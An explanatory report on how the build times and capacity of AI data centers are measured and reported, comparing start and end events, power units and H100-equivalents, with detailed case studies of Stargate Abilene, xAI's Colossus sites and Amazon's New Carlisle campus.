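# How the Build Times and Expansion Pace of AI Compute Are Defined, Measured and Reported

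## How an AI data center goes from bare land to running chips

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of several, that houses chips specialized for AI along with power and cooling equipment. Many of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, but Google also installs its own TPUs and Amazon its own Trainium chips. Operators network thousands of chips into a GPU cluster, which can work on a single job, such as training a large language model. Companies now advertise how quickly they build these sites, and outside analysts try to check those claims.

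Published build times vary widely. NVIDIA (2024) announced that it and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had built the Colossus supercomputer in Memphis and its supporting facility in 122 days. The research group Epoch AI gives a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing, the first ground work visible from above, to one gigawatt (GW) of power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

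All of these can be accurate because they cover different parts of the work, some much larger than others. This section follows the work in order, mostly at the campus in Abilene, Texas, which has an unusually full public record. Abilene is the first site of Stargate, the building program of OpenAI and its partners.

### From a power contract to a roof

A developer needs land and a source of electricity, and the electricity often takes longer to secure. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a grid connection grew from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, and Ohio's biggest utility at one point stopped taking requests. Developers who prefer to generate their own power can wait up to seven years for the large combined-cycle gas turbines that most US gas plants use. Crusoe, the company building the Abilene data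 center, avoided that wait by ordering 29 smaller turbines derived from jet engines. A build time measured from groundbreaking excludes all of this waiting. Abilene also started with a 200 MW substation, the yard of transformers that links a site to the grid, which had been there since 2022.

Then come the permits, typically for building, water and air quality. Data centers need an air permit because their backup generators burn diesel, and on-site gas turbines need one too. The time this takes varies enormously. Texas approved Crusoe's application for a 360 MW gas plant in six days, while in New Jersey opponents have repeatedly blocked the air permit for a Microsoft data center's power plant, and the alternative permit would take years. Nor does the paperwork always come before the digging. Crusoe began construction in June 2024 and filed for its power plant afterwards. (Cleanview's article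 implies a filing around August 2024; Cleanview's project timeline lists an application in January 2025.)

Once the ground is clear, the foundations, steel frame, roof and cladding are easy to follow from above. At a planned 1.2 GW site in its database, Epoch AI saw clearing begin on September 27, 2025, small sections of foundation by January 4, 2026, and steel and roofing under way on the first building by March 23. The pace was similar at Abilene, where Crusoe started vertical construction in September 2024, three months after breaking ground, and completed the first building shell in December. Two sites are too few to establish a typical pace, but bare land can evidently become a recognizable building in half a year.

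Outside the building, crews install rows of cooling units and backup generators and, if the existing substation is too small, build another. This equipment can delay a building that otherwise looks finished.

### From a roof to full load

Once the roof is on, crews still have to fit out the halls with power distribution and coolant pipes, then bring in the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. One of Nvidia's standard racks holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts at about ten times the load of a common non-AI rack. Air can't remove that much heat, so liquid has to run through metal plates mounted on the chips.

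Technicians then connect the racks and test the network. Chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so network congestion leaves expensive hardware idle. In its announcement, NVIDIA reports that the Colossus network achieves 95% data throughput, compared with 60% for standard Ethernet. This is a vendor's comparison for its own product, but it gives some idea of how much usable compute depends on this stage.

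Very little public evidence shows how long the indoor work takes, and Epoch AI's estimates are rules of thumb. By default, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation to cover fit-out, racks and network integration, and it allows more time if cooling or power equipment is not yet in place. For a campus whose completion dates come from Texas state filings, it adds six months to those dates instead. At the fast extreme, training at Colossus began 19 days after the first rack arrived on the floor, though NVIDIA does not say how many of the 100,000 GPUs took part in that first job.

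A data center reaches full load after it runs its first computing job, sometimes months after. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and by September 30 Crusoe (2025) reported "early training and inference workloads". Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a dated log of the site, puts full operation of the first building at about the same time, on the assumption that three months is enough to install some 50,000 GPUs. The third and fourth buildings looked complete from above in March 2026, but Epoch AI estimates late May for the start of their operation. Power and cooling faults can also interrupt a running site. They took Abilene offline for days at a time during its first winter, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites.

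### Overlapping stages and partial openings

In practice, these stages overlap. Racks were arriving in Abilene's first building in June 2025, although the interior work was not due to finish until September. By late September, that building was running, while the second still had construction trucks around it. The third had part of its cooling, the fourth had a roof but little else, and the 1 GW substation for the later buildings was incomplete.

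Some companies now plan to overlap the stages of a build as much as they can. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, said on December 3, 2026 that it can bring capacity online in about a year, down from about 30 months. *AWS cuts data center build time to 12 months from 30* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the 30 months ran from the signing of a lease. *AWS Reworks Expansion to Add Data Center Capacity in About One Year* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that factories now do about half of the electrical and mechanical assembly while crews build on site. AWS also treats each data-center room as a separate release. Some of the gain may therefore come from the smaller unit, since one room can be ready long before a campus is.

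In 2025, Meta put GPUs into climate-controlled fabric structures, known in the industry as tents, before the concrete walls of the permanent buildings had cured. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) dates the land clearing at one such project to April 27 and the first structures to June 22, eight weeks later. This was the fastest project in SynMax's 2025 dataset, though Meta's 11 projects as a group were slower than the industry average. Not every tent holds AI chips. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed one at Meta's Prometheus site from its count after an industry expert said that the tent served another purpose.

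Large campuses open one building at a time, so a single site can have several accurate build times. Abilene took about 16 months from land clearing to its first fully operational building and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 29 months to its eighth. Company announcements often leave out the steps in between, which makes it hard to tell how much capacity a site will have on a given date (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025).

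### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

Capacity itself comes in more than one unit. IT power is the most electricity that the computing equipment can draw: servers, network and storage. Total facility power adds cooling, losses in the power supplies, and lighting. The ratio between the two capacities is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness):

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

With a peak PUE of 1.4, 100 MW of IT power requires 140 MW of facility power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 1.4 by default and 1.2 for hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, whose buildings waste less power. Companies usually publish an average PUE instead, based on energy used over a period. AWS reports an average of 1.14. Peak PUE tends to be higher because cooling needs the most power on the hottest days. Actual consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

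Announcements seldom specify whether their megawatts are IT power or facility power, and mixing the two distorts estimates of progress. In April 2026, two of the eight buildings at Abilene were running, a quarter of the site. Oracle posted that month that 200 MW was operational there, while Crusoe (2025) had given the whole campus as 1.2 GW. Dividing Oracle's figure by Crusoe's gives only a sixth, because Oracle's was IT power and Crusoe's was evidently facility power.

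Power is still only a stand-in for computing capacity. To compare sites with different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak rate of 8-bit operations, the number format that most frontier training runs are thought to use. Nvidia's data sheet lists 3.958 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second for an H100, but that assumes a shortcut for data with many zeros, which most work can't exploit. Epoch AI therefore halves it:

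H100e = (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip) / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Abilene's first building holds about 50,000 newer Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 127,000 H100e, or roughly 2.5 each. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the campus as it opened. Facility power is IT power multiplied by 1.4.

| Buildings operational | Estimated date | IT power | Facility power | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
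| 1 | Sep 26, 2025 | 103 MW | 144 MW | 127,000 H100e |
| 2 | Dec 24, 2025 | 206 MW | 288 MW | 255,000 H100e |
| 4 | May 23, 2026 | 412 MW | 577 MW | 509,000 H100e |
| 6 | Sep 10, 2026 | 618 MW | 865 MW | 764,000 H100e |
| 8 | Nov 1, 2026 | 824 MW | 1,154 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |

On these numbers Abilene became a gigawatt site in November 2026 by facility power, and is not one by IT power.

A site with more power can also have less compute. Epoch AI ranks Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, first in the world by IT power, with 1,037 MW and an estimated 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, has less power, at 946 MW, but more compute, at 1,112,000 H100e. New Carlisle therefore has about 790 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2, likely because Amazon deploys its own Trainium chips while xAI mostly buys from Nvidia.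 However, H100e reflects only a chip's theoretical peak rate, not its memory or how well the network keeps it busy. At most sites, Epoch AI also has to infer which chips are installed.

### Builders, owners and trackers

Several companies can each describe the same site as theirs. At Abilene, Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure (Robb, 2025, *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*). Crusoe, the developer, puts up the buildings. Oracle, the tenant, holds the lease and also owns the chips, which OpenAI uses. Epoch AI's *Records* keeps owner and user in separate fields for this reason, and warns that the chip owner need not own the facility. The utility delivers grid power, often through a substation built for the purpose. For Colossus, the utility is Memphis Light, Gas and Water, which in May 2025 was supplying 150 MW, including 8 MW from an existing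 substation next door.

Among the outside trackers, Epoch AI publishes its data and calculations for free, and also sells custom research and advice. Its database covers 96 sites, which it estimates account for 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, sells its data center model to companies. SynMax monitors construction by satellite every week and shares its project-level forecasts only with clients. Sightline Climate, a market-intelligence firm for energy and climate, also sells its data. Cleanview tracks power plants and data centers, and offers a free summary of its 75-page report on sites that generate their own power. Outsiders can rework Epoch AI's estimates line by line, but they mostly have to trust the averages that the paid trackers publish.

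People who forecast AI progress follow these dates because a training run can only use chips that are already running. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. xAI trained Grok 4 on roughly 100,000 H100e, and Epoch AI calculated from that figure in late 2025 that the largest run two years later would need around 2.5 million. The biggest site now has 1.1 million. If the next, larger campuses open in 2028 instead of 2027, a developer that wants a run of that size on schedule will have to spread it over several sites.

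## What counts as the start of a build

Developers, reporters and analysts measure build time from different starting events. For Vantage Data Centers' Frontier campus in Texas, the possible starting events were spread over several months. Reports of the project surfaced in July 2025, Vantage formally unveiled it in August, and Oracle and OpenAI joined in October, according to w.media's *Vantage Data Centers breaks ground on data center campus in Texas*. Vantage broke ground after they joined.

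The table lists the main candidates, roughly in the order in which a project reaches them.

| Start event | Who counts from it | What it leaves out | How well an outsider can date it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | News reports, lists of planned projects | The site search, and sometimes the first weeks of work | To the day, but it may match nothing on the ground |
| Land purchase or lease | AWS, for its old figure of 30 months | The site search | Purchases usually appear in public deed records; leases often stay private |
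| Permit | Epoch AI, as an alternative to images | Land and power negotiations | To the day if the local government posts its files, otherwise poorly |
| Land clearing | Epoch AI, SynMax | Land deals, most permits, the wait for power | Within days or weeks, from satellite images |
| Groundbreaking ceremony | Developers and local officials | Any clearing before the ceremony | To the day, from press releases |
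| First steel or first structure | SynMax, for its forecasts | Clearing, grading and foundations | Within days or weeks, from satellite images |
| First rack delivered | NVIDIA, for its 19-day figure | All earlier construction | Only if a company discloses it |

Announcements are easy to date but a poor guide to construction. SynMax (2025) warned that many newly announced projects lacked tangible progress, such as cleared land or a visible structure. At one point, nearly 600 projects totaling over 30 GW had announced opening dates in 2026. By April 2026, SynMax considered only about 200 of them, totaling around 10 GW, likely to open that year.

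Even the satellite trackers differ in what they count as the start. SynMax records both land clearing and the first structure, but its forecasts run from the first structure to the date a project comes online. Its finding that the median build became five months shorter in 2025 therefore excludes the time between land clearing and the first structure. That took eight weeks at Meta's fastest tent project and about three months at Abilene, so counting from land clearing would add that much to their build times even if everyone agreed on the dates.

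Epoch AI uses "construction kickoff" as its start event, defined as the start of visible land clearing or construction and verified with satellite images or local permits. The advantage is that the same rule applies to every site, whatever the developer announces. Low-resolution images arrive about every three days, though clouds can hide the ground, and sharper images are available only sporadically. Permits may also lag behind the work. At a well-covered site, the resulting error in the start date is probably days or a few weeks, which matters little for a two-year build but quite a lot for a four-month one.

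The definition also assumes that the first work is visible from above. That is reasonable for a bare field but less so for an existing building, where crews can start indoors. The industry's most famous build time is for a project in an existing building.

### Colossus 1: 122 days and 19 days

On September 2, 2024, Musk posted that xAI had brought its Memphis cluster of 100,000 H100s online that weekend. He wrote, "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*). He did not define the start. Counting back 122 days from the post gives May 3.

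Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a dated log of the site, puts the first work on April 24, when a new road appeared beside the former Electrolux appliance factory that xAI was converting. It puts 100,000 chips on September 2, which is 131 days later and nine days more than Musk's figure. That difference is too small to count against Musk's figure, because the satellite images come every three days at best and can't show work indoors. Epoch AI's end date is also the date of the post and probably comes from it, so the satellite evidence is really only a check on the start date.

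The table puts the public dates in order. Two of them, marked "implied", follow from the companies' figures by subtraction.

| Date | Event | Days since first site work |
|---|---|---|
| Apr 24, 2024 | New road on the site | 0 |
| May 3 (implied) | Start of Musk's 122 days | 9 |
| July 3 (implied) | First rack arrives | 70 |
| July 22 | Musk announces that training has started | 89 |
| Aug 11 | 25,000 chips | 109 |
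| Sep 2 | 100,000 chips | 131 |
| Oct 28 | NVIDIA describes a doubling as in progress | 187 |
| Feb 17, 2025 | 200,000 chips | 299 |

An even shorter figure appeared at the time in the headline of Hetzner's article, which credits xAI with building Colossus in "just three months" and says the company selected its Memphis site only in June. The Greater Memphis Chamber confirmed the project that month (Teslarati, 2024), but if crews were adding a road in April, xAI must have chosen the building before then. Counting from the announcement, which came more than five weeks after the first visible work, makes the build look faster than it was.

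The 19 days from first rack to first training cover a much smaller part of the job. NVIDIA gives no dates, but the period probably ended on July 22, when Musk announced that training had begun at about 4:20 that morning, according to Digital Trends' *Musk promises to deliver ‘the world’s most powerful AI’* (2024). The first rack would then have arrived around July 3, ten weeks after the road.

The 122 days and the 19 days in NVIDIA's announcement almost certainly end on different dates, although they appear next to each other and a reader could easily assume they end together. A 122-day period ending on July 22 would have started on March 22, a month before any visible work.

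The start of training is also an easy end point to reach. Musk mentioned 100,000 H100s on a single network in his July post, but Epoch AI dates the first 25,000 to August 11 and all 100,000 to three weeks later. Either the first training job used a small part of the cluster or Epoch AI's August date is late. Either way, the 19 days are not the time it took to install 100,000 GPUs.

The 19-day figure was still repeated. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks* (2025) reports that xAI's GPUs "took just 19 days to set up", and compares this with the four years that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered usual. Four years must be the time for a whole project, since it can hardly be the normal gap between a first rack and a first training job. The comparable figure for xAI is at least 122 days.

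### What the Electrolux factory saved

Musk said at the launch of the Grok 3 model in February 2025 that he used an old factory because builders had quoted him 18 to 24 months for a new data center. He thought waiting that long would make losing "a certainty", so he looked for a vacant factory in good condition. NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer* quotes him as saying, "Well, we can't build a building, so we must use an existing building."

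The factory provided a shell but very little of the electricity xAI needed. Buntz (2025) reports in *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’* that the site initially had 15 MW of industrial power. Epoch AI estimates that the first 100,000 chips needed 139 MW of IT power, about nine times as much. xAI leased generators to make up the difference quickly. Buntz reports that it also rented a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States.

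Grid power came later and in stages, and xAI ran gas generators on site until the substations were ready, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. Epoch AI observed that the second substation was almost connected on March 6, 2025, when the site already had 200,000 chips. A developer that waited for grid power before installing chips could not have kept to this schedule, even if it had started with an empty factory.

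xAI also had a head start on hardware. Hetzner reports that it took AI chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. Time spent waiting for those chips does not appear in the 122 days either.

Abilene gives a rough idea of how much of Colossus's speed came from the building, since Abilene's first building is of similar size. Abilene took about 16 months from land clearing to a fully operational first building, while Colossus took a little over four from first site work to 100,000 chips. Most of the difference came before any racks arrived. Abilene received its first racks about a year after groundbreaking, and Colossus after about ten weeks. Abilene then took another three or four months to reach full operation, and Colossus took two.

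Abilene's first shell took six months from groundbreaking, so the existing factory accounts for perhaps half of the 12-month difference. Temporary power and cooling, and chips that were ready early, presumably explain much of the rest. This estimate is crude because stages overlap and skipping the shell does not save exactly the six months Abilene spent on it. Still, it suggests that the existing factory alone does not explain the difference.

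### The doubling in 92 days

xAI then expanded the cluster from 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives the time as 92 days, without a start date or an end date. Buntz writes of "another 92 days", as if the second period followed directly on the first. If so, it ran from September 2 to December 3, 2024.

That reading conflicts with xAI's own timeline. The same page places the doubling in February 2025, "276 days from groundbreak". The two shorter periods add up to much less:

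122 + 92 = 214 days

276 − 214 = 62 days

The 122 and 92 days add up to about two months less than the 276. The simplest explanation is that the 92 days started some time after the first 100,000 chips were running. If the 276 days began on May 3, like Musk's 122, they ended on February 3, 2025, and the 92 days began on November 3. NVIDIA had described the doubling as in progress on October 28, so the expansion was apparently under way slightly before the 92 days began. Perhaps xAI counted from the arrival of the first new racks, as NVIDIA did for the 19 days, but this is a guess.

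Epoch AI dates the 200,000 chips, which it breaks down into 150,000 H100s and 50,000 of the newer H200s, to February 17, 2025. That is 168 days after the first 100,000. This date, too, is softer than it looks. It fits roughly with what Musk had said, and on that day xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs, so the chips could have been in place for some weeks. (The number of chips is not quite settled either. xAI's page gives 200,000 H100s in one place and 180,000 in another.)

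The 92 days may be accurate for some part of the work, but nobody outside xAI can say which part. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 chips took about 154 days by xAI's timeline and 168 by Epoch AI's, so the 92 days don't cover that whole period. By either timeline, the second 100,000 chips took longer to arrive than the first.

xAI's longer total matches Epoch AI's dates more closely. xAI reports 276 days from first site work to 200,000 chips, and Epoch AI's dates give 299. Of the 23-day difference, nine days come from the start date and 14 from the end date.

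### Two start dates at New Carlisle

Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, began as farmland, so land clearing is a natural starting point for this build. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the clearing to February 9, 2024, in the northern section of the site and June 10 in the southern section. But DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), which draws heavily on AWS's account of the project, reports that construction began in September 2024.

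Both sources cover the same first seven buildings. Epoch AI estimates that these became operational on June 23, 2025, because their roofs had been complete for more than five months by then. The choice of start date alone changes the build time from 500 days, or about 16 months, when counted from February 9, 2024, to about 9 months when counted from September 2024.

(DataCenterNews also has the seven buildings running within seven months, which would be around April 2025. An earlier end date shortens both figures.)

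The clearing shows that work on the ground began before September, and Epoch AI's projection of when the campus's next buildings will open also points to an earlier start. Epoch AI estimates that buildings 1–16 took 22 months to go from visible foundations to operation, which they reached in March 2026. This puts the first foundations in about May 2024, four months before the reported start. They would have been in the northern section, since clearing in the south had not yet begun. February is therefore the better start date for at least some of the early buildings. For any on the southern land, June would be fairer, and the build time would be about 12 months.

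Steel was probably going up in September, since the foundations were in by May and the roofs were finished by late January. The September date for "construction" may therefore mark the start of vertical construction, which Crusoe dates separately from groundbreaking at Abilene. If so, a comparison should count Abilene's build from September 2024 as well, not from June.

### New sites, conversions and expansions

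A shared start event does not make build times comparable if one builder starts with an empty site and another with an existing factory. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, makes such a comparison in its prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It gives 122 days for the first cluster at Colossus and 91 days for the first at Colossus 2, and cites an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW data center on a greenfield site, meaning one with no existing buildings. SpaceX discloses that Colossus reused a factory shell, but it does not define the start of either count or give the size of the first cluster at Colossus 2.

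Other sources leave out this qualification. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, describe Colossus 1 as "erected from scratch in 122 days", although the building already existed. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* credits the factory for the speed of Colossus 1, but compares the six months that Colossus 2 took to reach 200 MW with about 15 months for projects by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. Abilene, the best-documented of those projects, was a new site, whereas xAI again fitted out a large industrial building for Colossus 2, according to Data Center Frontier. xAI's next project, in Southaven, Mississippi, is also a conversion. These comparisons show that conversions can be fast, but not how fast xAI would be on bare land.

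Expansions cause a different problem, because much of the work on a new building may be finished before the previous one opens. At another site in its directory, Epoch AI saw land clearing begin in November 2021 and estimates that the first building became operational in April 2024, more than 28 months later. The second followed seven months after that, in November 2024, and added another 79 MW of IT power. Seven months is a fair measure of how quickly capacity grew at that point, but the second building took longer than that to build, since its roof was already complete in about March 2024, before the first building opened.

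The same thing happened at New Carlisle. Epoch AI estimates that buildings 8–11 became operational six months after the first seven, but building 11 had its roof six weeks before the first seven opened. Timing an expansion from the previous opening therefore leaves out most of the construction.

Build times are therefore comparable only when they start from the same event, and new sites, conversions and expansions of sites that already have power need separate averages. Colossus 1 was a conversion that took 131 days to reach 100,000 chips, followed by an expansion that took up to 168 days to add another 100,000. Neither time belongs in an average with new sites such as Abilene or the first buildings at New Carlisle. A conversion has no land clearing, so the closest equivalent is the first visible work on the site. The first rack's arrival is a better starting point for measuring how fast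 crews can install and start up the hardware in all three kinds of build, if the company discloses the date.

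## What counts as completion

On September 30, 2025, Crusoe announced that the first phase of the Abilene campus, a pair of buildings, was "up and running". Converge Digest's *Crusoe Energizes Abilene Data Center Online with Oracle and NVIDIA GB200 Racks* reported that Crusoe had energized the phase, and RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* described both buildings as "already live". These descriptions are not equivalent, because an energized building has live power but may contain no working chips. Epoch AI now counts only one of the two buildings as having been fully operational at that time.

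Companies and analysts use at least eight events to mark the end of a build. The table lists them in their usual order for a single building or phase. On a large campus, these events overlap across buildings. At Abilene, for example, the last building's frame went up after the first building had started operating.

| End event | State of the site | Example (at Abilene unless noted) |
|---|---|---|
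| Frame topped out | The steel frame has its last beam | Eighth building, November 2025 |
| Roof closed | Crews can work indoors in any weather | All eight buildings by July 28, 2026 |
| Building handed over | The tenant has a finished building, often without chips | Vantage's first building in Shackelford County, Texas, due in late 2026 |
| Energized | The building has live power | First two buildings, which Crusoe expected in the first half of 2025 |
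| First job | Some chips are working | By September 30, 2025 |
| All chips of a phase running | The phase has its full computing capacity | First two buildings, December 24, 2025 (estimate) |
| 1 GW reached | Total facility power is at least 1 GW | November 1, 2026 (estimate) |
| Whole campus done | Every planned building is operational | November 1, 2026 (estimate) |

The early events are the easiest to see from outside but the furthest from usable compute. Crusoe topped out the eighth building almost a year before its estimated opening, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025). Crews enclosed each Abilene building in less than eight weeks, but each data hall took roughly 10 months from start to energizing, according to the construction magazine ENR. The shell is also a small part of the cost. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's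 *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) for Building 3 lists the shell at $292 million, while Epoch AI estimates $3.9 billion for a whole building with its chips.

Handover causes more confusion, because companies use "delivered" for two different events. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) notes in a footnote that Vantage's delivery date for its first Shackelford County building is the day the tenant receives a completed building. Full operation comes later. Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk used the same word on September 10, 2026, when he told investors that six Abilene buildings, representing 618 MW, had "been delivered to the customer" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*). Oracle puts its own chips into buildings it leases, so Epoch AI assumes he meant that the chips were in place and ready to use. A building can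 therefore be handed over twice, first to Oracle without chips and then to OpenAI with them.

Whether a project was on time can depend on what "energized" means. In March 2025, Crusoe expected to energize the first two buildings in the first half of that year, according to insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025). Racks started arriving in June, so some power may well have been on by then, in which case Crusoe met its target. But if the phase was only energized in September, as the Converge Digest headline suggests, Crusoe was about three months late.

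### "First operational" and the 1 GW threshold

Epoch AI uses two end events to compare sites. "First operational" is the first indication of live electrical load or operation, which Epoch AI infers from official documents or from images of a finished building with cooling and power equipment. The "1 GW threshold" is when total facility power first reaches 1 GW. A site can reach either one before the whole campus is finished, and can reach the first with only a small part of its chips running.

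The threshold date can also be late. New images and filings arrive only occasionally, and Epoch AI warns that a site may therefore already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time Epoch records the first gigawatt.

Many of these dates depend partly on the companies' own statements, and companies use "operational" differently. Some call a site operational when it starts to draw power, and others when the compute clusters first come online. At Colossus 1, the four-month build time changes by six weeks depending on whether it is measured to the first training job or to the full 100,000 chips.

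In its log for Abilene, Epoch AI records when Building 1 was in *full* operation, assuming that all of the building's chips were installed by then. The first live load must have come earlier, sometime between June and late September 2025. Under a strict reading of Epoch AI's term "first operational", Abilene's build time would be slightly shorter than the 16 months usually given.

### Stargate Abilene, building by building

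Epoch AI dates the land clearing for Buildings 1 and 2 to May 31, 2024. In November 2025, it captioned a satellite image from September 26 by saying that both buildings were likely fully operational. In its current log, Epoch AI now applies that judgment only to Building 1, where cars were neatly parked. Building 2 still had trucks and construction equipment around it, and Crusoe's announcement did not say that both buildings were fully operational.

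The log now lists Building 2 as opening on December 24, 2025. That is the planned completion date in a state filing for its data halls and offices, so it isn't evidence that the work finished on time. The images support the date only loosely, because Building 2 looked unfinished on September 26 and as finished as Building 1 on January 15, more than three months later.

This affects Abilene's reputation as a record build. Cleanview counts 12 months for the first two buildings, from the start of vertical construction in September 2024 to Crusoe's announcement. It calls this faster than any other timeline it has measured. The same two buildings took almost 19 months if counted from land clearing to Epoch AI's date for Building 2. About four of the seven extra months come from the earlier start and the rest from the later end.

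Buildings 3 and 4 may have looked finished before they were fully working. On January 15, 2026, Building 3 appeared to have all its power and cooling equipment, and Building 4 about 80% of its chillers. By March 24, both looked complete, but Epoch AI saw fewer parked cars there than at Buildings 1 and 2, and took this as a hint that crews were still bringing Buildings 3 and 4 up to capacity.

State filings seemed to point to an opening around then. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists March 21, 2026, as the completion date for Building 3's interior, and gives the same date for Building 4. But the filings are weaker evidence than their exact dates suggest. Building 3's shell and interior are both listed as starting on March 21, 2025, although the interior work is supposed to take place in "an existing" shell. Both jobs are also listed as lasting exactly one year, so someone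 probably entered a standard planning period. The interior budget of $384 million is also far too small to include the chips, so the building would still lack most of its hardware when the filed work was complete.

### The April 2026 correction

In the first version of its Stargate report, published on April 17, 2026, Epoch AI counted 0.6 GW as operating at Abilene. This was the combined facility power of four buildings, at 147 MW each, and included Buildings 3 and 4 on the assumption that they had opened around April 1.

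Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational there. Each building has about 103 MW of IT power, so this matched two buildings, not four. Epoch AI corrected the report on April 23, cutting the operating capacity to 0.3 GW and the compute from 500,000 to 250,000 H100e. It also moved completion of the campus from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth. (One sentence escaped the correction, and still has four of the eight buildings running.)

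The images showed the buildings accurately, but the estimate wrongly assumed that a building that looked finished was full of working chips. In its changelog, Epoch AI moved the opening of Abilene's Buildings 3 and 4 from April 1 to late May. Because Abilene's capacity is added in large steps, dating the opening about seven weeks too early had doubled the estimate of what was running.

The replacement date, May 23, is also uncertain. Epoch AI set it a month after Oracle's post, and noted that the buildings would then have taken about 16 months from land clearing, as Building 1 did. Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, reports that Buildings 3 and 4 were still not online in June.

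Oracle's chip deliveries offer a way to check this. Magouyrk said in September that Oracle had delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene in its first fiscal quarter, which runs from June to August, and that this was 1.9 times the volume of the quarter before (Constellation Research). The earlier figure follows by division:

131,000 / 1.9 ≈ 69,000 GPUs from March to May

69,000 + 131,000 = 200,000 GPUs from March to August

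At 50,000 GPUs per building, Buildings 3–6 need exactly 200,000. If Buildings 1 and 2 already had all their chips by March, Oracle had delivered only 69,000 of the 100,000 chips for Buildings 3 and 4 by the end of May. One of the two may have been fully running on May 23, but probably not both. Epoch AI's log would then be a few weeks early again, though the gap would be much smaller, with 200,000 chips listed as on site against about 169,000 delivered.

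The same calculation suggests that Buildings 5 and 6 had their chips by the end of August. Epoch AI lists them as operational on September 10, but that is the date of Oracle's call, so it is the latest likely date. This is still among the best evidence for any opening at Abilene, because it comes from the owner of the chips and the 618 MW equals six times the 103 MW per building.

### The last two buildings

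No comparable statement supports the opening of Buildings 7 and 8, and Oracle gave no date for them on the September call. On July 28 they had roofs, and fit-out was under way. Epoch AI estimates that they became operational on November 1, 2026, by comparing them with Building 3. Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September. The log lists Building 3 as opening in April, seven months after that September, so Epoch AI allows seven months for the remaining work.

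Epoch AI dropped the April date when it corrected the log. If Building 3 instead opened on May 23, it needed almost eight months from that stage, and the estimate for Building 8 becomes about November 18 by the same reasoning. If Building 3 opened a few weeks later still, the estimate for Building 8 would move into December. But Oracle was delivering chips almost twice as fast in the summer as in the spring, so the last buildings may have needed less time than Building 3.

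Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, an automatic changelog, shows no change to Abilene between November 6 and December 5, 2026, so the campus's completion remains plausible but unconfirmed.

Abilene may have reached 1 GW slightly before all eight of its buildings were complete. With a peak PUE of 1.4, seven buildings have about 1,010 MW of facility power. Epoch AI dates the last two buildings to the same day, so in its timeline the site reached 1 GW and was completed at the same time. But with a peak PUE of 1.3, the site would need all eight buildings to reach 1 GW, and with 1.2 even eight would fall just short.

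Whether a whole campus counts as complete also depends on where its boundary is drawn. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, but gave up the extra 900 MW in March 2026, and Microsoft took it over. Epoch AI now tracks that land as a separate site. Its *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* dates the start of land clearing to November 2025 and projects that the first building will open in September 2027. If OpenAI had kept to its plan, the eight buildings would be a little over half of an unfinished campus.

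### Build times at three gigawatt sites

Epoch AI estimates that three sites in its database have reached 1 GW of facility power. The table gives each site's build time from land clearing, which is dated from satellite images. Every later date in the table is inferred and marked with an asterisk, though some have better support than others.

| | Stargate Abilene | New Carlisle | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
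| Kind of build | New site | New site | Existing building, then expansion |
| Land clearing | May 31, 2024 | Feb 9, 2024 | Feb 28, 2025 |
| First operation | Sep 26, 2025* | June 23, 2025* | Oct 19, 2025* |
| IT power at first operation | 103 MW | 398 MW | 239 MW |
| **Months to first operation** | 15.9 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| 1 GW of facility power | Nov 1, 2026* | Mar 23, 2026* | June 15, 2026* |
| Facility power on that date | 1,154 MW | 1,092 MW | 1,324 MW |
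| **Months to 1 GW** | 29.0 | 25.4 | 15.5 |

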